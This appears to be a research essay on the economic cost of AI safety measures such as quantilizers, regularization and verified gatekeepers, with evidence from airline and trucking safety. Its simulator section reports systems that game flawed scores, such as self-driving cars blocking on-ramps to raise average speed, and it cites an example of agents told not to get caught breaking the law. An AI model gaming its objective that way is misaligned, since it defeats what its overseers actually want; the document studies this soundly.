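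Leike guessed that making InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time and about three months later on, because OpenAI could reuse its code and data. The performance tax was negative for most uses, since people preferred even a small InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

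Leike proposes measuring the performance tax as the extra compute the safer model needs to match the less safe one. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but it should be 30%, because the model would have produced one of the four anyway.

This measure suits weak optimization badly. If a human-like plan costs one cent to generate and the company keeps the cheapest of a hundred, the extra computing is 9,900% but costs only 99 cents. Extra computing also cannot properly make up for the remaining gap, because the planner leaves that gap on purpose. A company that drew thousands more plans to close it would raise the limit on harm. The gap in dollars is a more useful measure here.

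A large percentage increase in cost can also be harmless when it applies to a small part of the total. In one of Leike's examples, safety research done by AI systems costs 1% as much as developing the next model. A tax of 1,000% on that research raises its cost to only 11% of the cost of developing the model.

### Young's geometric definition

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives the term a mathematical definition for changes inside a neural network. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Safety training moves the point by at most a distance B. For one capability, at an angle α to the safety direction,

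tax rate = (cos α)²

With several capabilities, the rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that they span. If training changes the capability by C, the largest possible safety gain is

safety gain = C × cos α + sin α × √(B² − C²)

Suppose the angle is 120 degrees, so the two directions partly oppose each other and the tax rate is 0.25. Training that leaves the capability unchanged can still achieve a safety gain of 0.87B. Getting the remaining 13%, for the full gain of B, reduces capability by 0.5B.

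The tax rate alone doesn't show whether improving safety reduces capability. At 60 degrees the rate is also 0.25, but the change that most improves safety improves the capability too. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that every safety gain requires a loss of capability. That is true only when the two directions are exactly opposed. The formula also gives 1 when they coincide, and then safety and capability rise together.

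Young also splits the rate into two parts. One part arises because a model has to fit unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. If 100 unrelated capabilities point in random directions, this part is about 100 divided by the number of dimensions, so it falls from 2.4% at 4,096 dimensions to 0.6% at 16,384. The other part arises because the tasks themselves overlap, so it remains however large the model is. For instance, knowing a lot of chemistry may be inseparable from knowing how to make dangerous compounds.

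The theory applies only to small changes and average behaviour, and it takes the safety direction as given. Young compares it with earlier experiments but accepts that many other models would fit them equally well. The theory also describes a different performance loss from the one in the planning example. A quantilizer's gap comes from good plans that it does not use, and a larger model does not narrow that gap while q and the human plans stay the same. If better optimizers let rivals get closer to the true optimum, the quantilizer's disadvantage grows.

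### Measured losses

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure what a satisficer or quantilizer costs an airline, a trucking company, a retailer or a power generator. The closest measurements come from simulators, and most concern regularization, a related method that penalizes a system during training for departing from trusted behaviour.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025) includes a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The real goal is to reduce total commuting time, but the training score rewards average speed. Under full optimization, the self-driving cars raised average speed by blocking a motorway's on-ramps, which let the main road flow freely while cars on the ramps stood still. The table gives results on the real goal for this simulator and two others. Values closer to zero are better.

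| Task | Trusted behaviour | Full optimization of the flawed score | Best regularized result | Training on the real goal | Share of possible gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |
| Insulin doses, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |

In traffic, the regularized system halved the commuting time of the trusted behaviour, but commutes were still 24% longer than under a system trained on the real goal. In the pandemic simulator, it missed most of the possible gain. The performance lost to caution therefore varies a great deal from task to task, although in all three cases fully optimizing the flawed score was far worse than not optimizing at all.

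These results somewhat overstate how well regularization works, because they use the strength that scored best on the real goal for each method. A company can't choose that way if it doesn't know what its objective omits. *MONA* (2025) likewise notes that, for regularization in general, the right strength is hard to judge when the overseer cannot detect the exploit. One of the six methods in the traffic simulator also gave very different results across five training runs, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong even at that method's best setting.

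In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained systems to do well even if the real goal was the least favorable one consistent with an assumed correlation between goal and score. This gave better worst-case results than the earlier method across five simulated tasks. Assuming a weaker correlation makes the system more cautious, so its designers still have to decide how far to trust the score.

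Weaker selection does not always reduce performance. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm generate 75 possible movements at a time and score them with a predictor that contained deliberate errors. When the predictor exaggerated the arm's response, an arm that always took the top-scoring movement safely completed 47.8% of tasks. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring movements more likely to be chosen, raised this to 52.2%. An arm that used no scores completed 43.8%, and very weak selection lost most of the gain. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so chance could explain a difference of four points, but weaker selection gave a similar improvement when the predictor had a second kind of error.

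Carey tested quantilizers on two simple control tasks and a pinball game. They beat full optimization of a flawed score in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two they did slightly worse than imitation, so a quantilizer does not always improve on the people it learns from.

In energy planning, accepting a plan slightly more expensive than the best one can leave a lot of room for other aims. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) studied investments for an industrial site in Germany under several possible futures for energy and carbon prices. A plan that was optimal for one future could cost up to 30.9% more than necessary in another, while the most robust plan never cost more than 2.2% above the best. Allowing any plan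 within 3.5% of the best gave a range of possible investments about 60% as wide as allowing 10%. A company could use that freedom to meet goals that its cost model leaves out, but much of it consists of buying surplus equipment that would hardly ever run.

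## The argument that competition rules out weak optimization

For the company in the example above, choosing from the best 10% of human plans costs 16.6% of operating profit a year. Competition might seem bound to get rid of such a planner, whatever harm it prevents. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A weak optimizer produces more expensive plans than one that searches as hard as it can.
2. The extra cost is large compared with the firm's profit margin.
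3. Rival firms do not bear the same cost.
4. Customers will not pay more to cover it.
5. Competition drives the firm out, or pushes it to copy its rivals, before the benefits of caution appear.
6. Firms therefore abandon weak optimization.

This argument is a reconstruction. The writers who come closest to making it were discussing AI far more powerful than a route planner, and mostly sacrifices larger than a percent or two of cost.

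### Natural selection, races and three kinds of competitiveness

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) makes the case in Darwinian terms. Natural selection works on any population whose members vary, whose later generations resemble earlier ones, and whose variants spread at different rates. He expects AI systems to meet these conditions because companies will adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever works best for competitors. In one example, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell them not to get caught. The less responsible companies' agents generally do better because they have more options, even if they rarely break the law. A quantilizer has a similar disadvantage because it can't use a plan that its trusted distribution doesn't contain.

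In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) apply this to companies that build and use AI. They argue that firms with rigorous safety procedures will be slower and may lose to less careful competitors, so even firms that want to take care are likely to follow those competitors.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story in which software automates the management of companies, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Eventually a network of automated companies runs almost without human control and uses up resources that people need to survive. The versions differ in which jobs disappear first and in how banks and governments respond, but competition leads to the same outcome each time. Critch calls such a process agent-agnostic because it does not depend on any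 particular company, and if one holds back, another takes its place.

Kokotajlo (2020) makes a more qualified version of the argument in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. He separates how well an AI system does its task compared with rival systems (performance), how much it costs to build and run (cost), and how soon it is ready (date). A weak route optimizer need not cost much more to run than a strong one, but it performs worse because its plans are more expensive. Impact regularization modifies AI designs so that they deliberately avoid large effects on the world. Kokotajlo expects it to compete well in an economy that AI takes over gradually, but badly when world leaders use AI advisers in a struggle for power.

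Kokotajlo also accepts that some AI systems will cut ethical corners and gain an advantage from it. But he thinks the advantage may be small, and a small advantage matters only when competition on cost and performance is extremely intense.

Hendrycks's main historical evidence is that AI developers moved from rule-based programs such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to deep learning, which is much harder for people to inspect. Deep learning brought enormous gains in performance, so the change does not show that developers would give up a safety property for an advantage as small as 1%.

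Many AI experts worry about competition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 of them to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, and the experts on average gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. But they were rating races between AI developers or between states, which have little to do with how a trucking company plans its routes.

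### Whether the last percent is a real saving

A company usually uses a model to estimate what a weaker plan costs, and those estimates contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is right on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated.

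Suppose a dispatcher compares three plans that would each actually cost $100,000. The software's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1,000. On average, the lowest estimate will be about $850 too low. With 30 plans it will be about $2,040 too low, and with 1,000 plans about $3,240. Comparing more plans therefore increases the estimated saving, even though the plans all cost the same.

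Real differences between the plans weaken the optimizer's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their 2007 correction, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations for three equal options, 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for options one standard deviation apart. Near-optimal plans have very similar costs, so the curse should be close to its strongest among them.

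If true costs and errors are both normally distributed, and the errors are independent of the true costs,

real saving = modelled saving × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true costs among the plans and E is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, only half of the modelled saving is real. The company that seems to lose $6.8 million a year by choosing from the best 10% of plans would then really lose $3.4 million.

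This reduces the cost of weak optimization but does not eliminate it. When every plan's estimate is equally unreliable, shrinking all the estimated savings by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged, so the plan with the lowest estimated cost is still the best bet. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind, which a company can make while optimizing as hard as before.

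The ranking of plans can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose plans cost $105 on average, with a standard deviation of $2. The model estimates that a familiar plan will cost $101, with a typical error of 50 cents, and that an unusual one will cost $100, with a typical error of $2. After adjusting for these errors, the company should expect the familiar plan to cost $101.24 and the unusual one $102.50. A planner that stays close to familiar plans may then spend less than a hard optimizer. The company could get the same benefit by adjusting each estimate for its reliability, if it knows which ones to distrust.

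How much this matters depends on the business. Road distances are easy to measure, and an error that affects all plans equally, such as a wrong fuel price, barely changes how they rank. Forecasts of traffic, delays or customer demand are much more likely to produce false savings.

Researchers often evaluate such savings badly. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in *Management Science* from the past decade that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, and all but two evaluated the new decisions with a predictive model. Making the model accurate, or fitting a separate one for the evaluation, doesn't reliably remove the bias this introduces. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an optimizer chooses people or items whose scores are too high by chance. Refitting the predictive model on other data while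 keeping the same choices does not undo that selection.

A better method is to look at past decisions made at random. Some refugees, for example, happened to go to the city that the program would have chosen for them, and their actual employment shows how well its choices work. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism with one group that had designed a refugee-matching program, the group used such methods to establish that its program produced real gains. So the curse is a reason to test a claimed saving, which may turn out to be real.

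A delivery company can run its own experiment by using the cautious planner at some depots and the hard optimizer at others. If weekly costs at a depot vary by about 5% for unrelated reasons, the company needs roughly 390 depot-weeks on each planner to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference. With 20 depots on each, that takes about 20 weeks, but a company with only three depots might never detect the difference.

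### Avoided failures, insurance and liability

A firm with a real gap loses less profit when the plan affects only part of its costs, but that part grows as AI takes over more decisions. If the 2.4% gap in the example applied to all the company's costs instead of 30% of them, the company would lose more than half its profit. Hendrycks and Critch both have in mind companies that hand most of their decisions to AI, where the gap would apply to nearly all costs.

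The loss in profit also doesn't account for the accidents that caution prevents. Suppose a hard optimizer gives the company a 4% chance each year of an accident that costs it $200 million, perhaps because its plans exhaust drivers without anyone noticing. If choosing from the best 10% of human plans lowers that chance to 0.4%, the company avoids an expected loss of $7.2 million a year, slightly more than the $6.8 million it gives up. These figures are invented, but they show that a fairly small reduction in the risk of a large accident can offset the whole loss in profit.

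Insurance could make this benefit visible sooner. An insurer that set its price at the expected loss would charge the company $8 million a year if it used the hard optimizer and $800,000 if it used the cautious one. The manager would see the difference in this year's accounts without waiting for an accident. But to set those prices, the insurer has to know that the planners differ in risk, and it has no claims data on harm that nobody has identified. It might still offer a discount for staying close to plans with a long safety record.

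Legal liability deters a company from carelessness only if the company expects to pay for the damage. A company worth $200 million that risks causing $2 billion of harm can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it has too little reason to be careful. Much of the harm may also be hard to trace to a planner. If tired drivers have slightly more accidents across a whole region, no one can prove from a single crash that the schedule was at fault.

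Hendrycks and colleagues give three cases in which the prospect of paying for harm did not prevent it. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, set out to design and build the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. A jury later held Ford liable, but people had already died. Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a pesticide plant leaked gas that killed thousands of people. As profitability fell, its owner had cut costs by neglecting maintenance and staff training.

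Bhopal is the most relevant case for a thin-margin business, because it suggests that a company may spend less on safety when its profits are low. All three cases involve known kinds of danger and large savings in time or money, so they are only indirect evidence about a planner with a 2% gap. They also leave out companies that avoided disaster because fear of a lawsuit kept them careful.

### Rivals that hold back too

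Rivals may share most of the cost of caution without any agreement, by buying the same software with the same default settings. A law can also require all of them to be cautious. And if hard optimizers cause accidents, the rivals that use them also bear costs, though perhaps later.

Critch would reply that if a single trucking company turns off the cautious setting and lowers its rates, the others have to follow or lose business. Hendrycks similarly argues that even if some developers build safe systems, others won't.

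Rivals may still choose caution voluntarily if the danger is great enough. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, models two players who each decide whether to develop powerful AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. For an initial period of T years, this restriction leaves them with a fraction a of the value that unrestricted AI would produce, and after that they get the full value. Discounting each year by a factor d, his assumptions imply

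share of value kept = dᵀ + a × (1 − dᵀ)

If the period is ten years, the fraction is 16.9% and the discount rate is 5.33%, a player keeps about 66% of the value. Under Dalrymple's other assumptions, the game is then a stag hunt, in which each player is better off choosing safety if the other does too. If the period is 30 years and the fraction is 3%, a player keeps about 23% and neither player wants to cooperate. For shares in between, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from cooperating but each gains more by defecting.

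In this model, giving up a third of the value can be rational, even though it is a far bigger sacrifice than a 2% planning gap, because an accident would destroy everything for both players. A trucking company that overworks its drivers mostly harms the drivers and other people on the road, so its owners have much less reason to hold back, even if doing so costs little. Even in a stag hunt, each player has to trust the other not to defect, which is easier with two players than with thousands of trucking companies.

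### Customers who need a guarantee

Most people who order a parcel do not know how the company planned the van's route, and would not pay more for a cautious planner. But a hospital that depends on a delivery, or a grid operator that has to prevent blackouts, may care a lot about rare failures. Such customers may refuse to let AI make certain decisions unless someone can show that it is safe. A cautious system can then earn more than a hard optimizer because customers allow its use.

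Suppose the company in the example needs its insurer's approval before software can set its routes, and the insurer approves only a planner that stays close to what human dispatchers have done. The company must then choose between using human plans as they are and using a planner that picks from the best 10% of them. The planner adds $7.6 million to a profit of $26.6 million. A hard optimizer would have added another $6.8 million, but if the company's rivals need the same insurer's approval, they can't earn that money either.

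The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has based part of a £59 million programme on this kind of commercial case. Dalrymple, who designed the programme, argued that unreliability keeps companies from using advanced AI in much of their business, and that safety guarantees could change this. He wrote that a safe system also has to be "an acceptable substitute" for less safe ones, or its safety will not matter. The possible applications he listed included dispatching power plants, managing stock and planning last-mile deliveries.

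Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI system within agreed limits. For an electricity grid, it would work roughly as follows:

- Engineers and AI systems build a mathematical model of the grid and state what must not happen, such as a blackout.
- An AI system searches for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of a blackout below a set limit.
- A much simpler program, which people can check thoroughly, verifies the proof.
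- If the controller's safety can't be verified in some situation, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

The backup reduces performance only while it is running. If it costs 10% more to run than the main controller and is used 5% of the time, it raises the average cost by 0.5%. A thin-margin business may find that easier to accept than a planner that is conservative every day.

However, a gatekeeper differs from a weak optimizer because it lets the main controller optimize as hard as possible within the verified limits. If customers accept a gatekeeper, the need for approval gives them no reason to prefer a quantilizer. The gatekeeper also depends on a model of what can go wrong, so it offers less protection against harm that the model leaves out. And approval adds no value where nobody requires it. Trucking companies, for example, have used route-planning software for decades without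 asking their customers.

In November 2025 ARIA changed the programme, cancelling an £18 million plan to fund a specialized machine-learning team. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying that general AI models had improved much faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he wanted the team to develop would probably soon appear anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

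The new programme thesis, Ammann's revised *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and puts cybersecurity first. Ammann judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now invites proposals only for secure software, and the call for gatekeeper products in areas such as energy networks has closed.

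These changes are weak evidence against the commercial case. ARIA stopped funding the machine-learning team because it expected the technology to arrive anyway, which if anything makes the products easier to build. Ammann still expects benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year in areas that demand guarantees, including grid balancing and supply chains. But the revised thesis includes much less hope that the whole industry will soon adopt gatekeepers together, and it postpones the applications that would show whether an ordinary logistics company will pay for one.

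Some of that work continues. According to ARIA's page on its funded teams, a group led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is now developing systems with industrial partners. Medicines are a promising place to start because a late or spoiled delivery can cost far more than the transport, so a company that ships them has much more to gain from a guarantee than one that hauls gravel.

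### How soon competition acts

Competition has to drive out the cautious firm before the benefits of caution appear, or that caution may prove justified. In the accident example, a company with the hard optimizer has a 66% chance of going ten years without an accident (0.96 to the tenth power). If it does, it will have earned $68 million more than its cautious competitor. About two in three such companies would therefore look better managed for a decade, although the risk they take costs them more on average than they save.

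Bankruptcy and slow growth would rarely remove the cautious company in that time, because in Alchian's account a company needs only a positive profit to survive. A trucking company with a slightly lower margin falls behind over decades. Kokotajlo also notes that outcompeting more scrupulous systems takes time, although small differences outweigh luck given enough time.

Hendrycks thinks that AI will shorten the wait, since selection depends on the number of generations, and AI systems could pass through a great many in the time a company takes to grow or fail. Selection was slower in his own example from the software business. Users came to see Microsoft's Internet Explorer as slow, unstable and insecure, a much larger handicap than 1%. Yet Microsoft, which had protected the browser by making it hard to remove, gave it up only in 2022, about 14 years after Google released Chrome. The company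 survived by replacing it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Copying is the more serious threat to a weak optimizer, because it doesn't require any firm to go bankrupt first. A manager can change a quantilizer from the best 10% of plans to the best 1% in a minute, and the company in the example would save $3.9 million a year. A manager under pressure to improve next quarter's results could make this change without thinking of it as a safety decision, especially if nothing has gone wrong so far.

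Firms do not always copy a better method quickly, though. Trucking companies took years to profit from on-board computers, and retail chains still set prices that earn them less than they could. A manager also has to notice that a rival is more efficient, and rivals do not publish their routing costs. Better AI will probably make such savings easier to find. The cautious setting is therefore most likely to stay in place when a company's owners have written it into policy, or when an insurer or major customer requires it.

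### The viability test

Whether a firm can keep a weak optimizer depends on its margin, the cost of the gap and any benefits it receives in return. Let m be the operating margin it would earn with a hard optimizer, at the prices that its competitors' planners allow. The weak optimizer has a gap g on a share s of the firm's costs, so it adds g·s·(1 − m) to costs, as a fraction of revenue. The test needs three more quantities:

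- φ is the part of the extra cost that the firm does not recover in its price.
- b is the yearly benefit of caution to the firm, such as lower premiums or new contracts, as a share of revenue.
- r is the lowest margin that the firm's owners and lenders will accept.

The firm's margin with the weak optimizer is m − φ·g·s·(1 − m) + b. If that is less than r, the firm can't continue for long. Rearranging gives the condition under which weak optimization is untenable:

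φ·g·s·(1 − m) − b > m − r

The left side is the net cost of caution, and the right side is the profit the firm can spare.

φ is close to 1 for a firm that bears the cost alone in a highly competitive market, and close to 0 for a regulated utility that can pass the cost on to customers. It can exceed 1 if the firm also loses sales. In the earlier market of four firms with fixed costs, an extra dollar per unit would have added $5 to one firm's costs at its old output, but its profit fell by $7.36, so φ was about 1.5.

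The table applies the test to three cases. The first two use ATRI's average trucking margins for 2025, and the third is the company from the earlier examples. All three use the 2.4% gap from choosing among the best 10% of human plans. The affected cost shares, the minimum margins, φ = 1 and b = 0 are assumptions.

| Case | m | s | r | Net cost of caution, % of revenue | Profit to spare, % of revenue | Result |
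|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truckload carrier | 0.4% | 60% | 0% | 1.4 | 0.4 | Clearly untenable |
| Less-than-truckload carrier | 11.6% | 60% | 6% | 1.3 | 5.6 | Clearly viable |
| Example company | 4.1% | 30% | 3.5% | 0.68 | 0.60 | Just untenable |

The truckload carrier fails even if its owners accept zero profit. Choosing from the best 1% of plans, with a gap of 1.0%, would still cost it 0.6% of revenue. To keep the more cautious setting, it would need benefits worth about 1% of revenue, or $1,800 a year for a truck that drives 80,000 miles. The result depends on the year. At a margin of 4%, the same carrier could afford the planner, so a company might adopt it in a boom and drop it in the next freight recession.

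The less-than-truckload carrier has more than four times the profit it needs to cover the gap. Its minimum margin is higher because its terminals tie up capital, but the result would be the same at any minimum below about 10%.

For the example company, small changes reverse the result. The company passes if caution brings benefits worth 0.1% of revenue ($1 million a year), if it can recover 15% of the extra cost from customers, if half of the modelled gap is estimation error, or if it chooses from the best 1% of plans. It fails by more if its lenders require a margin of 3.8%. Nobody is likely to know these quantities precisely enough to be sure whether such a company passes.

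Critch asked for a definition of the "tolerable level" of competitive pressure in each kind of production. The test partly defines that level for pressure on costs, because it shows how thin margins can become before a firm can't afford a given amount of caution. Like the break-even gap, it is only a rough guide to survival, because it leaves out cash reserves and debts.

A firm that passes may still choose to abandon weak optimization. The benefits of caution, b, make up for the lost profit only if they are at least φ·g·s·(1 − m). If b were zero, the less-than-truckload carrier could raise its profit margin by 1.3 percentage points by switching to a hard optimizer. Competition would not force it to switch, but a manager whose bonus depends on profit might do so anyway.

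## When a safety cost binds every competitor

A manager who can raise a carrier's profit margin by dropping its cautious planner has little reason to keep the planner, unless the law makes every carrier equally cautious. Airlines, trucking companies and power generators already work under such laws. Their safety rules forbid some of the cheapest plans, but these industries can still operate on thin margins, mainly because customers pay most of a cost that all competitors share.

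### Fuel reserves, driving hours and spare power plants

An airliner on a domestic flight in the United States must carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to an alternate airport if one is required, and then fly for another 45 minutes. Most flights land with this reserve unused, but carrying it burns extra fuel.

A common rule of thumb is that each hour of flight burns additional fuel equal to about 3% of any extra weight. The reserve weighs three quarters as much as an hour's fuel, so carrying it increases fuel burn by about 2.25% (0.75 × 3%), however long the flight. For the world's airlines in 2026, that would come to nearly $8 billion, or 16% of operating profit. The reserve requirement itself costs less, because many countries require only 30 minutes for jets and any sensible airline would carry some reserve anyway. Airlines pay for the fuel first and recover most of the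 money through fares.

American truckers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window, according to the trade news site FreightWaves. Suppose a truck averages 55 miles an hour and has $300 a day of costs that don't depend on distance, such as loan payments and insurance. These costs come to 49.6 cents a mile if it drives for 11 hours and covers 605 miles, but would come to 45.5 cents if it could drive for 12 hours and cover 660. The 4.1-cent difference is more than four times the 0.9 cents a mile that the average truckload carrier earned in 2025. Freight rates can rise to cover it because every carrier has the same limit. Drivers paid by the mile lose 55 miles of pay a day unless their rate goes up.

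Grid operators in North America must hold enough spare capacity to replace the largest single source of supply if it fails. If that source is a 1,000-megawatt plant, the operator might hold back plants that cost $30 per megawatt-hour to run and use plants that cost $40 instead, which adds $10,000 an hour to costs. At a market price of $40, each plant held back gives up $10 of profit per megawatt-hour. Markets that buy reserves are usually designed to pay it at least that much, so a generator with a thin margin can provide reserves without losing money. The operator charges the cost of reserves to the companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses, and they add it to their customers' bills.

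Regulators can measure fuel on board, hours at the wheel and spare generating capacity. The quality of maintenance, training or driving is much harder to measure, so companies have more freedom to save money in those areas.

### Airline profits and accidents

If financial pressure reduces safety where the rules leave room, less profitable airlines should have more accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, using the model

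expected accidents = departures × e^(b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The other factors included average flight length, the airline's experience and the year. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident also reduces profit in the year it happens.

She estimated b at −0.97. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher therefore went with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. A 1% rise in an airline's costs takes roughly one point off its margin, which by this estimate means about 1% more accidents. The effect is small, and it is uncertain because chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time if profit made no difference.

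Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, which would produce the same pattern. Rose checked this by comparing each airline with its own long-run average. The estimated effect became larger and more precise, so lasting differences in management are unlikely to explain it.

Small airlines seem to account for most of the link. Among them, a one-point fall in margin was associated with 2 to 3% more accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect, although the estimates are too rough to rule out equal effects. Rose found a sharper contrast in incidents, which are hazards that cause no serious injury or damage. A one-point rise in margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and about 1% more at large ones. The incident data are less reliable than the accident data because airlines have some choice about what to report. Rose suggests that small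 and large airlines may differ because regulators supervise large airlines more tightly, or because large airlines find it easier to raise money in a bad year.

Later researchers disagree about how profitability is related to safety. In *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024) classify six of ten earlier studies as having found a link. The count is a poor summary because the studies asked different questions. One of the other four, *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry* (Wang, Hofer and Dresner, 2013), found no direct link but modelled an indirect one, in which an airline's finances affect its spending on safety, which in turn affects accidents.

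Pérez-Granja and colleagues also analysed quarterly data on American airlines from 1991 to 2018. Accidents are so rare that most quarters have none, so they modelled the chance of having any accident separately from the number of accidents. More profitable airlines were less likely to have an accident, and their accidents were less severe. But among airlines that had accidents, the model predicted more accidents at the more profitable ones, so the overall effect of profit is hard to judge.

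Managers' profit targets may also matter. Madsen (2013) studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. His university, BYU, reported that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and that each 10% deviation from the profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This may be because an airline just short of its target can reach it by trimming safety spending, while an airline far below cannot. Pérez-Granja and colleagues instead say Madsen found more accidents below the target and fewer above it.

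Financial pressure that affects all airlines at once can also reduce safety. In *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, Stamolampros (2022) compared monthly accidents and incidents at American airlines with economic conditions. Safety was worse when fuel prices, short-term interest rates or stock market volatility rose. He considered two explanations, that managers cut corners and that worried employees make more mistakes. The evidence for the first, from records of health and safety violations, was stronger than the evidence for the second, from employees' online reviews.

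When fuel becomes more expensive for every airline, none falls behind its rivals because of it, but managers still look for savings. A safety cost that every competitor bears therefore protects safety only if companies can't recover the money by cutting something that regulators don't measure.

### Trucking finances and crashes

The evidence from trucking is more mixed. Congress's auditor, GAO (1991), combined financial reports from larger American carriers with government safety audits from 1984 to 1986. Two years after making a loss, carriers had an accident rate 27% above that of the whole group. On five of the seven financial ratios GAO tested, the weakest firms had the highest accident rates. In a separate survey, the lowest-paid company drivers had about twice the odds of a recent citation or warning for speeding or breaking the hours rules.

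In *Motor Carrier Industry Profile* (Corsi, Barnard and Gibney, 2002), the relationship between carriers' safety and profitability depends on the measure of safety. Of 656 carriers recently reviewed by government inspectors, the 553 with a satisfactory rating had costs averaging 97% of revenue, a margin of 3%. The other 103 had costs averaging 104% of revenue, a loss of 4%. But across all the carriers in the data, the same cost ratio had almost no correlation with crashes, vehicle defects or drivers' violations. Return on assets had a slightly stronger correlation, −0.064 with the government's accident score, which accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in that score between carriers.

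Crashes are rare and partly due to luck, which may hide a modest effect. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a carrier with a poor safety record may lose customers and pay more for insurance. Britto, Corsi and Grimm (2010), in *The Relationship between Motor Carrier Financial Performance and Safety Performance*, reduced this second problem by comparing 657 carriers' finances in one year with their safety in a later year. Financially stronger carriers had better safety records afterwards.

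Soro, Haworth and colleagues (2023) surveyed 69 Australian trucking firms for *An examination of the relationship between financial performance and safety factors* and found that the financially healthy ones more often had skilled drivers and new or well-equipped vehicles. Contrary to the general pattern, *Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates* reports that among nonunion American carriers, the link between finances and preventable accidents was weaker after deregulation, although deregulation exposed carriers to more competition.

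Interest rates provide a better test of cause and effect because a driver's behaviour does not determine the general cost of borrowing. *The Need for Speed* uses satellite tracking and loan data from South African minibus taxis and finds that lower interest rates reduced the most severe misconduct. Minibus taxis are very different from American freight, but their owners also run small businesses with little money to spare.

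### What electronic logging changed

For decades American truckers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. From December 18, 2017, the government required nearly all of them to use electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate. It had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied the law's effects in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*. Their data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the law changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group for smaller carriers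 that had probably waited until the law required the devices.

Drivers obeyed the hours rules more often. Supply Chain Dive reports that the share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% under light enforcement, then 2.5% under strict enforcement. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely.

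After the electronic logging device mandate, accidents rose 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks, according to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*.

Scott and colleagues call this offense displacement, meaning that people break monitored rules less often and other rules more often. For example, a driver might have covered 660 miles in 12 hours, at 55 miles an hour, and logged only 11. Once a device records the hours accurately, the driver has to average 60 miles an hour to finish the same trip in 11 hours and earn the same pay, which the device does not prevent. Earlier research had linked fatal truck crashes more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so replacing longer hours with faster driving could make the roads more dangerous.

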